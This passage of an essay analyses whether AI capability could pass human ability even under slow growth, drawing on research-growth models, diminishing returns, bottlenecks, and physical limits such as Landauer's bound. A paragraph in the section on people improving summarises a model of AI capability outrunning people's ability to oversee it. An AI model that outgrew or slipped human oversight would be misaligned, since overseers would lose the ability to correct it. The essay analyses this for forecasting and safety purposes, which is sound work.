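| e^(−A) | like log t | about 3 × 10^43 |
| A^(−999) | like t^0.001 | about 10^1,997 |
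| 1/A | like √t | 4,950 |
| 1 | linear | 90 |
| √A | like t² | 13.7 |
| A | exponential | 2.3 |
| A² | infinite at a finite date | 0.09 |

In the first three rows, every gain makes the next one slower. The last row is hyperbolic growth, which passes 100 after 0.09 years and reaches infinity after 0.1.

In the first two rows of Ord's table, t^0.001 is ranked as faster than log t because it outgrows log t in the long run. But t^0.001 takes vastly longer to reach 100, and it only pulls ahead once capability is above about 9,000. Mathematicians rank growth rates by what happens as time goes to infinity, so a function ranked as faster can still take longer to reach an ordinary threshold.

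Every rule in the table gets AI past 100 because every formula gives positive growth at every level. This follows from choosing simple formulas. Ord makes a similar point about a family of economic models that treat diminishing returns as a power of A. In those models, diminishing returns alone can never halt the rise, but he calls this a by-product of their simple form and says that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. Fitting a power law to past AI progress therefore can't show that AI must surpass people, because choosing that curve already assumes there is no ceiling.

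The equation also leaves out time. It makes speed depend only on how capable AI already is, so it can't represent a slowdown caused by, for instance, a fall in funding. This matters because the same curve can have different causes. The fourth curve approaches 90 because its speed falls as it nears a ceiling, but exactly the same curve results if there is no ceiling and the gains fade by about 2 percent a year because people put in less effort. The two cases produce different curves only when somebody intervenes. If people had put in enough extra effort from the start to double the speed, AI with a ceiling would approach 90 sooner but never pass it, whereas with fading effort the limit would rise to 170 and AI would pass people after about 41 years.

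### Improvement in rounds

AI developers improve their systems in steps, by training a new model or finding a better method, so Ord also treats growth as a series of rounds. His "boundlessness condition" is that the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite number. The gains may shrink, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

Ord's example is a gain of 1/n in round n: one point, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. The total eventually passes every level, because the gains can be grouped into blocks that each add more than half a point. The third and fourth gains together add more than a half, because each is at least a quarter. The next four also add more than a half, because each is at least an eighth, and the same holds for the next eight, the next sixteen and so on. Gains of 1/n² (one point, then a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth) shrink so fast that they add up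 to only about 1.64 points.

Suppose AI capability starts at 10 and human capability stays at 100. If AI gains 1/n² in round n, it never reaches 11.65. If it gains 1/n, it passes humans after about 7 × 10^38 rounds. If it gains 1/n^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n, its capability is bounded at about 110.6, but it still passes humans after more than 10^97 rounds.

Nobody could tell from the early results that one of the last two series is unbounded and the other has a ceiling. Even in the hundredth round, their gains differ by less than 5 percent. Ord says that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because his conditions concern the entire future of the process. The same applies to slow growth. A hundred years of steady improvement would be some evidence that improvement will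 continue, but it would fit curves with or without a ceiling.

Ord mainly examines what it takes for capability to reach infinity at a finite date. The time per round, which he calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He thinks this highly unlikely. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay in the feedback loop rules out an explosion in their models. Neither result affects the slow argument, which only needs capability to pass 100 some day.

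Rounds that get longer are a bigger problem for the slow argument. Suppose that every round adds a full point, but each takes twice as long as the one before, starting with one year. Then 90 rounds take about 10^27 years. That could happen if each new generation of AI needed twice as much testing as the last, or a factory that took twice as long to build. So dating the crossing requires knowing both the size of the gains and the time between them.

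In Li and colleagues' model, the wait for each improvement is random, and each improvement multiplies capability by a random factor greater than one. Capability is still certain to pass every finite level, even where returns to research are too weak for an explosion. This result also comes from an assumption, which is that the size of every improvement is drawn from the same distribution, so the thousandth is on average as large in percentage terms as the first. Li and colleagues say that their results may not hold if improvements depend on each other or if capability can suffer setbacks.

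### The same progress on different scales

This section has so far assumed an agreed way to measure capability as a number. Ord points out that even if people agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. Depending on the scale they chose, the same progress can look linear, exponential or bounded.

His example is chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, chosen so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Suppose that a program starts 400 Elo points below the human champion and gains 50 points a year. Its rating rises linearly. Each 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, so the program's odds of beating the champion grow exponentially, from 1:10 at the start to 1:1 in year 8, 10:1 in year 16 and 100:1 in year 24. Leaving aside draws, its chance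 of winning rises over the same period from 9 percent to 50, 91 and 99 percent, and can never exceed 100.

Ord says this has caused confusion in papers that contrast linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere. It also means that whether growth is "unbounded" can depend on the choice of scale. From the same games, one person could say that chess programs improve without limit and another that they are approaching a ceiling.

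The crossing date doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The program draws level with the champion in year 8 whether the scale shows ratings, odds or chances of winning. Likewise, any change of scale leaves the date when AI overtakes people unchanged, as long as higher scores stay higher and the threshold is converted to the new scale too.

A line that rises forever proves that AI will surpass people only if human ability has a finite value on the same scale. A suitable logarithm turns the fourth curve, which approaches 90 but never reaches it, into a straight line that rises by one point a year forever.¹ The new scale stretches the distance just below 90 to infinity, so the human threshold, at 100 on the old scale, has no place on it. The line therefore doesn't show that AI will eventually surpass people, although on a graph it would appear to.

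¹ The new score is 50 × ln(80/(90 − A)), which equals t at every date.

Ord gives a similar example about reliability. If a system fails on one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, the number of tasks between failures grows tenfold at each step. That number can rise to infinity, but the success rate, which goes from 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9, cannot exceed 100. Ord applies this to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. It wouldn't mean infinite or even human-level intelligence, because the system might still be poor at learning continually or at anything else the test left out.

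A harder problem arises when two measures rank systems differently, because they can then give different crossing dates. Ord's example is "effective compute", which combines computing power with how efficiently an AI system uses it. Even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI good at work whose results can't be clearly graded. AI could then be infinitely far ahead on one measure and behind people on another. The slow argument works only if the measure ranks systems by what keeps people in control. A rise in some easily measured quantity isn't enough.

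The choice of scale also explains part of a disagreement between Bostrom and Thorstad. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom took past progress in hardware and software to show that intelligence doubles every 18 months. Thorstad replied that fifty years of better hardware had produced diminishing gains in intelligence, so growth had been sublinear. This difference matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because Bostrom uses the doubling time to argue that further improvement gets easier, but it matters less for the argument from slow growth. If both men rank the same systems in the same order, they should agree on the date at which AI passes people, even if one calls the growth exponential and the other sublinear.

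### When people improve too

The threshold may not stay at 100, because people's tools improve as well. Suppose AI starts at 10 and gains one point a year, while people start at 100 and gain half a point a year. AI passes them after 180 years instead of 90. If people gain 0.9 points a year, it takes 900 years, and at 0.99 points it takes 9,000. If they gain a full point, AI stays 90 points behind forever, even though its growth is unbounded.

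AI can also improve faster than people every year and never catch up. Suppose AI starts 90 points behind. People gain one point a year, while AI gains one point plus an extra 20 in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and so on. The extra gains add up to 40, so the gap shrinks towards 50 points and never falls below that. This is the convergence result applied to the gap, which can keep shrinking towards a limit above zero just as capability can keep growing towards a limit below the threshold.

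With growth in percentages, the gap in points can mislead in the opposite direction in the early years. If AI grows by 2 percent a year from 10 and people by 1 percent a year from 100, AI catches up in relative terms the whole time and passes people after about 234 years. Yet the gap in points widens for about the first 164 years, from 90 to roughly 254.

The threshold may also rise as AI improves, because people can use AI to keep up with AI. In a very simple model, people score 100 by themselves and can add half of AI's capability by using it as a tool. The threshold is then 100 + A/2, where A is AI's capability, and AI has to reach 200 to pass people who use it. If they can add nine-tenths of its capability, it has to reach 1,000, and if they can add 99 percent, 10,000. If people can always use all of AI's capability and still contribute something of their own, AI never passes them. The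 model quantifies Vinding's point that human thinking and tools work together.

A ceiling on AI matters much more when the threshold moves in this way. AI that levels off at 120 would pass people who stay at 100, but not people who can add half its capability to their own. AI on the square-root curve would still pass them, but after 36,100 years instead of 8,100.

Li and colleagues model a related race, between AI capability and people's ability to oversee it. A fixed share of research effort goes into oversight and the rest into capability. Whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on the exponents in the growth equations, which set how strongly each side's progress builds on itself. The share affects the long-run outcome only when the exponents are exactly balanced, so in this model permanently giving oversight a larger share would normally not be enough if its underlying growth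 were too slow. The model is deterministic and very simple, and Li and colleagues say their numerical illustrations are not forecasts.

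## Models of research effort and diminishing returns

The rule dA/dt = f(A) leaves out who does the research. The speed of progress depends on how many researchers there are and how hard the next improvement is to find. The economist Charles Jones built both of these into a model of economic growth in 1995, and several researchers now apply its central equation to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the stock of useful ideas. In the AI versions, it is the capability or the efficiency of AI systems. The rest of the equation works as follows:

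- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. If it doubles, progress is twice as fast.
- λ (lambda) allows for wasted effort when many people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they are only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth each time A doubles. If β is 3, they achieve an eighth.

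Economists call the model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but exponential growth can last only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which the basic model doesn't explain.

### Four cases

Suppose again that AI capability starts at 10 and the human threshold stays at 100. AI improves at a rate of 10 percent a year to begin with, λ is 1, and β is 3, a value that economists have estimated for research in the wider economy. The outcome then depends on who does the research:

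| Researchers | AI capability in the long run | Passes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant number of people | grows like t^(1/3) | after 3,330 years |
| People, growing by 1 percent a year | grows exponentially | after about 354 years |
| People, shrinking by 1 percent a year | levels off at 31.4 | never |
| AI systems on a fixed stock of computers | grows like √t | after 495 years |

The case with a constant number of people is the easiest to solve. Moving A to the left of the equation and adding up the gains over time gives

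A^β = A₀^β + βδL^λ t

where A₀ is capability at the start. The right side rises in a straight line, so in the long run A grows like t^(1/β), which is sublinear if β is above 1. Growth is unbounded whatever the value of β, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. It can still be far too slow to matter. If β were 10, AI would take about ten billion years to reach 100.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. In the table, this is only a third of a percent a year, because most of the extra effort offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Even so, AI passes people in less than a ninth of the time it takes with a constant workforce.

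AI capability has a ceiling if the research workforce shrinks steadily. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year forever, their total future work will equal what today's workforce would do in 100 years. When λ is 1, capability depends only on the total amount of work, so a finite total takes AI to a finite level.

In the last case, AI does the research. If C is the available computing power and A is how efficiently AI systems use it, the AI workforce is L = C·A. Ord substitutes this into the equation and gets:

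dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Each improvement still makes the next one harder to find, but it also lets the same computers run more researchers. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers outweigh the added difficulty and growth is hyperbolic. With β at 0.5 instead of 3, AI passes 100 in under 14 years and reaches infinity after 20. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater than λ, growth keeps slowing but remains unbounded, with A growing like t^(1/(β−λ)). An intelligence explosion therefore requires λ to exceed β, but the argument from slow growth does not.

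This case is limited as evidence that AI will pass people, because models of this kind start with AI that can already do research as well as people can and don't explain how it got that far. They apply to the later progress from matching individual researchers to passing people with all their tools and institutions. Ord also points out that A here measures efficiency, not intelligence, so explosive growth would be a "labour explosion". He suggests treating the model as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

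### Running out of researchers

The shrinking workforce comes from Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, where he asks what would happen to growth if the world's population declined. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and in the United Nations data that he uses, high-income countries average 1.7. In his model everyone produces ideas, so fewer people means fewer ideas. If A initially grows at rate g and the population shrinks at rate η (eta), then A approaches

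A₀ (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

and never passes it. With growth of 1 percent a year, a population falling by 1 percent a year and β estimated from past research, income per person levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

In Jones's model, progress levels off only because too few people are left to find new ideas. The ideas themselves never run out, so more researchers would restart progress.

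A ceiling of this kind doesn't always keep people ahead. If β is 1 instead of 3 in the example with AI, capability rises towards 110 with the same shrinking workforce and passes 100 after about 230 years. Whether a decline in research prevents the crossing depends on how fast research declines and how much harder the remaining ideas are.

Jones says that his results aren't a forecast, and that AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards growing while the population falls. That would keep AI progress going as well, provided that people build AI that can do research before the population becomes too small to build it.

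The basic equation also omits the loss of knowledge. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole. Over a long enough period, they would matter a great deal. If 1 percent of capability were lost every year in the example, AI would get no further than about 21.5 even with a constant workforce, because at that level each year's research would only replace what had been lost. Software is easy to copy, so a loss on that scale seems unlikely while civilization is stable, but the slow-growth argument may require it to stay stable for thousands of years.

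### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of β is an empirical question. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, using data on computer chips, agriculture, medicine and individual companies. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If 100 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, each contributes 0.02 percentage points. If it later takes 1,000 researchers to keep growth at 2 percent, their productivity has fallen by 90 percent.

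"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is best known for its result on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Its case studies all show the same pattern of rising research effort and falling research productivity. According to Jones, they put β at about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is three-quarters.

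Moore's law is a poor example of the idea, sometimes drawn from these findings, that progress must run out. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Chip research became much less productive per person but was still one of the most successful research programs in history.

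The improvement in chips did depend on adding researchers, though. With λ set to 1, the equation implies that chips would have improved roughly a thousandfold by 2014, rather than about three-millionfold, if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. Falling research productivity makes growth more expensive, and growth slows when people stop paying for more researchers.

### Thorstad's five reasons

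Thorstad relies on Bloom and colleagues for one of his five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. His target is sustained, accelerating growth, so his reasons need sorting again for the slow argument:

| Reason | Effect on the slow argument |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence | Sets a burden of proof, but doesn't slow anything down |
| Good ideas become harder to find | Delays the crossing, and can prevent it if research effort shrinks |
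| Bottlenecks hold back the whole process | Delay the crossing, unless a necessary step stops completely |
| Physical constraints close off ways to grow | Could prevent the crossing, if the limit is too low |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Delays the crossing while computing power keeps growing, and can prevent it otherwise |

The burden of proof is lighter for slow growth, at least until the growth has to last for thousands of years.

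Thorstad compares the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and those left are shrewder and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

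Thorstad is probably right about diminishing returns, but drug companies still find drugs, and crop yields still rose. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and the argument from slow growth may not require research to go much further than that.

The bottleneck argument comes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. The same would apply to AI research if some part of it, such as building a factory, stayed slow. This is a serious problem for an intelligence explosion, which needs research to keep getting faster. But research capped at ten times today's speed would still advance every year, so the cap doesn't limit what research can eventually achieve.

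Thorstad's last reason rests on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared the computing power used with the performance achieved in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. As Thorstad reports it, computing power grew exponentially in every field while performance improved only linearly.

The slow-growth argument needs only linear improvement in AI capability, but the exponential growth in computing power behind that improvement is a problem. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one point to AI's capability. Going from 10 points to 100 then takes 90 doublings, or about 10^27 times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, this takes 180 years. If it instead grows each year by an amount equal to its starting level, this takes about 10^27 years. If computing power stops growing,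 AI capability does too, unless researchers find better ways to use the computing power they have.

The finding also depends on the scale used to measure progress. As Ord's chess example showed, "merely linear" progress in ratings may understate the gains in games. But changing the scale doesn't reduce the computing power that each gain required.

### When AI does the research

Thorstad's critics reply that AI could supply the extra research effort. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper pointed out that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, as long as AI can do most economically useful work and economic output can be turned into more AI workers. Another commenter answered that Thorstad doesn't treat diminishing returns as decisive but asks for an argument strong enough to overcome them.

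In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. The outcome then depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in performance when total research effort doubles. In the equation, r is λ divided by β, so growth is explosive if r is above 1. The wider economy's β of 3 gives an r of one-third, while the figure for chips is about 5. Whether AI software would grow explosively depends on which of these it resembles.

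They explain the two outcomes with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers researchers can run twice as many systems on the same computers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two systems finish in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting faster, and the number of systems reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers, the doublings slow down, taking 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and so on.

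Eth and Davidson call the slower outcome a "fizzle", in which growth slows but has no ceiling. In their example, the AI workforce reaches a thousand times its original size after about 19 years and a million times after about 1,100. A fizzle can also start quickly. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down.

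Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has become more efficient with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The research group Epoch had done this for several fields, with central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, such as new abilities, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

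The slow argument is much less sensitive to the exact value of r. In the example that starts at 10, with AI doing all the research and λ at 1, AI passes 100 after about 26 years if r is 0.9 and after about 21 years if r is 1.1. The crossing dates are only five years apart, even though capability reaches infinity in finite time only in the second case. Lowering r to one-third has a larger effect, delaying the crossing to 495 years.

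### Estimates with partial automation

AI doesn't yet do all the work of AI research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the observation that AI agents contribute to research by themselves but find only the easy improvements. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spent about 16 hours on each one-percent gain, mostly on ideas that didn't work. When METR had six AI models work on a March 2026 version that people had already highly optimised, the models made only small contributions.

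If AI can do only some research tasks, running more copies of it doesn't replace the people who do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, criticises the standard equation for ignoring this. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

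Tadepalli therefore splits research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. In his model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does a huge amount of work on its own tasks, but the rest still get done only as fast as people can do them. Without efficiency gains, AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks as its capability grows.

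He estimates a return for each, which has to be above 1 for an explosion. The computing power needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he combines the growth in AI's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take people, and gets 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

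Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws. His estimate is consistent with the earlier ones he lists, whose central values range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

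In 7 percent of the draws, neither return was above 1, but AI progress is still unbounded. People in the model can do every task, so research never falls below what the human workforce could do by itself, and that minimum alone is enough for unbounded growth. But the model keeps the workforce constant, so it does not cover Jones's shrinking population.

The model also includes a precise version of the possibility, raised in Vinding's account, that some human contribution stays essential. The share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, so ten doublings leave about a hundredth of a percent of it. He chose this formula because it is simple and lets him use data on partial automation, so the fact that the share never reaches zero isn't evidence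 that people will always be necessary.

At the recent growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a thousand researchers would become eight billion in about 18 years, so the human workforce can't keep growing this fast. If AI can't take over much of the work by then, AI research will move towards the case with a constant number of people, where progress slows down but is unbounded.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

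Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments and for training new systems. Eth and Davidson discuss both needs and concede that either could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

Past software progress took place while the computing power available for experiments was growing rapidly. Researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale. If so, ideas would run short much sooner with a fixed amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that small experiments can be used to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

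Training is a bottleneck because a new system can take months to train, however clever its designers are. Eth and Davidson think researchers could use some efficiency gains to shorten training, perhaps eventually to almost nothing, but Ord doubts this. The argument from slow growth doesn't depend on shorter training, since a new system every six months would be fast enough.

AI could also help to design better chips and build more of them. Forethought has estimated the probability that each feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself once AI research is automated. Its estimates, based on judgement rather than measurement, are about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops as reinforcing each other, with higher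 economic output also paying for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines that can produce more machines would greatly raise economic growth, while automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it.

The crossing remains possible despite all these bottlenecks, as long as some progress continues. Eth and Davidson do expect a different kind of limit, with r eventually falling to zero, because a fixed amount of hardware must have a best possible use, and once researchers have found it, further effort can't improve the software. They see no good reason for this limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research, since humans are presumably just the first animals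 on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The growth equation can't be used to locate the limit because its simple form omits it.

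## Physical and theoretical limits

A machine can't pass every finite level of capability as a formula can, because it needs space, energy and time. On current theories, as Garrett points out in *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (2011), a finite volume of space has only a finite number of states available for computation. Garrett's paper is speculative, and he leaves open that deeper physics might lift this restriction, but unbounded growth is impossible under physics as it stands. Kelly is therefore probably right that every dimension of intelligence is finite. AI can still surpass people, however, if the limits are above the human threshold.

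### Landauer's bound and the brain

Ordinary computers constantly erase information. An AND gate, a basic part of a processor, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses this example to explain why most processors discard up to one bit per gate in every cycle.

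In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit always costs a minimum amount of energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second.

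The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measures computation in floating-point operations, each a single calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. He finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 are enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are required at under 10 percent. He also stresses that the science is far from settled.

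If Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is right, an ordinary computer at this temperature could do at most seven million times as much as a brain on the same power. That ratio, 7 × 10^21 divided by 10^15, is only an upper bound because it compares bit erasures with arithmetic operations, and one arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. Real chips also use far more than the minimum energy for each erasure.

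Landauer's figure also gives only an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. A brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation that matters erases at least one bit, that many operations a second must be enough to match it. The real requirement could be millions of times lower, because the brain also uses energy to keep its cells alive and to send signals. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method airtight, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound.

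The bound applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never discards any, could in principle avoid it, but would need a very different design. Other limits would still apply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists the speed of light, Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a finite space with finite energy can contain.

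### Chips and power

Present chip technology will run out of improvements long before chips reach Landauer's minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient CMOS chips, the type in almost all modern computers, could become. They counted the energy used to switch transistors, the energy used to charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to current that leaks through transistors even when they aren't switching. A transistor needs roughly ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably, and they assumed that one operation on four-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Wires account for a growing share of the energy, because a centimetre of wire takes about as much energy to charge on a small chip as on a large one.

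Their central estimate is a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Each operation would still use as much energy as about 74,000 erasures at Landauer's minimum. Efficiency has doubled roughly every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace chips would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s.

Dividing Carlsmith's figures by this ceiling gives the power that the best possible CMOS chips would need to match one brain, or all eight billion:

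| Operations a second per brain | Power for one brain | Power for eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.002 watts | 17 megawatts |
| 10^15 | 0.2 watts | 1.7 gigawatts |
| 10^17 | 21 watts | 170 gigawatts |
| 10^21 | 210 kilowatts | 1.7 million gigawatts |

If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, two large nuclear reactors could power as much raw computation as all human brains combined. If it takes 10^17, the best chips would be about as efficient as the brain, but a machine could use more than the brain's 20 watts. Even at 10^21, matching one brain would take no more power than a strong car engine delivers. Only matching all human brains at 10^21 each looks out of reach, since that would take about 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

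These figures cover only arithmetic, and they are rough because Ho and colleagues aimed only to be right within a factor of ten. Carlsmith warns that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to use its arithmetic capacity, that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it. Still, a single H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, AI companies have had enough arithmetic capacity for a human-level system for years and are missing something other than arithmetic.

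The supply of power is also limited. People use about 20 terawatts from all sources. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 170,000 terawatts, and the Sun radiates about 4 × 10^26 watts in total. If power use grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal the Earth's sunlight in about 460 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,500. The slow argument sometimes requires growth to last that long, but power use couldn't grow exponentially for the whole period.

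Whether physical limits matter depends on how much AI gains from more computing power. In an earlier example, each doubling of computing power added one point, so AI needed 90 doublings to get from 10 points to the human threshold at 100. Suppose it starts with one gigawatt of 2023 chips. Raising their efficiency to the CMOS ceiling provides fewer than 8 doublings, and capturing the Sun's entire output provides about 58 more. Physical limits would then keep AI at about 76 points, below the threshold. But if each doubling added five points, AI would need only 18 doublings, and about 1,300 gigawatts of chips at that efficiency ceiling would be enough, which is less than a tenth of the power people use today.

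Better algorithms can also reduce the need for power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed result has been falling about threefold a year, equivalent to more than one and a half doublings of computation. Nobody knows how long this can last, but each year it continues reduces the number of doublings that must come from chips and power stations.

### Expansion into space

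The Sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so a civilization that needed more power could look elsewhere. Ord calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic". Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years an expanding civilization can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of that sphere grows with t³. (The galaxy is a flat disc, so the number of stars within reach eventually grows more slowly than that.)

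Cubic growth speeds up in absolute terms but eventually falls behind any exponential. Its growth rate is 3/t, or 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a millennium. Each time the elapsed time doubles, resources grow at most eightfold, which is three doublings. If AI gains one point per doubling of computing power, it gains at most three points in that time, so its capability grows logarithmically. The AI stuck at 76 points would need the output of about 17 million more Suns to reach 100. The galaxy has that many stars, but even light takes many centuries to reach them.

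There may be a final limit in the very distant future. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, and the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could persist forever by becoming ever slower and colder. Garrett cites an objection by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that temperatures can't keep falling indefinitely if the universe's expansion is accelerating, as it appears to be.

### Universal intelligence

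The computer scientist Marcus Hutter approached the limits of intelligence from the opposite direction, by asking what a perfect reasoner would do if computing power were free. With Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, he defined a score for the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

An environment is a simulated world with its own rules and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, compared with about a millionth for one with a 20-bit program.

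Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, giving more weight to simpler ones. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that made that observation likely. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward across them. AIXI explores only when the information is likely to increase later reward. It is the best agent on average, so a specialist may still beat it in a particular environment.

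Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score cannot grow without bound. It is a weighted sum of an agent's performance in different environments, each rated from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1. The highest possible score, achieved by the theoretical agent AIXI, is above the human level, but nobody can calculate how far above because neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, report that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. This is good evidence against a purely logical barrier at the human level.

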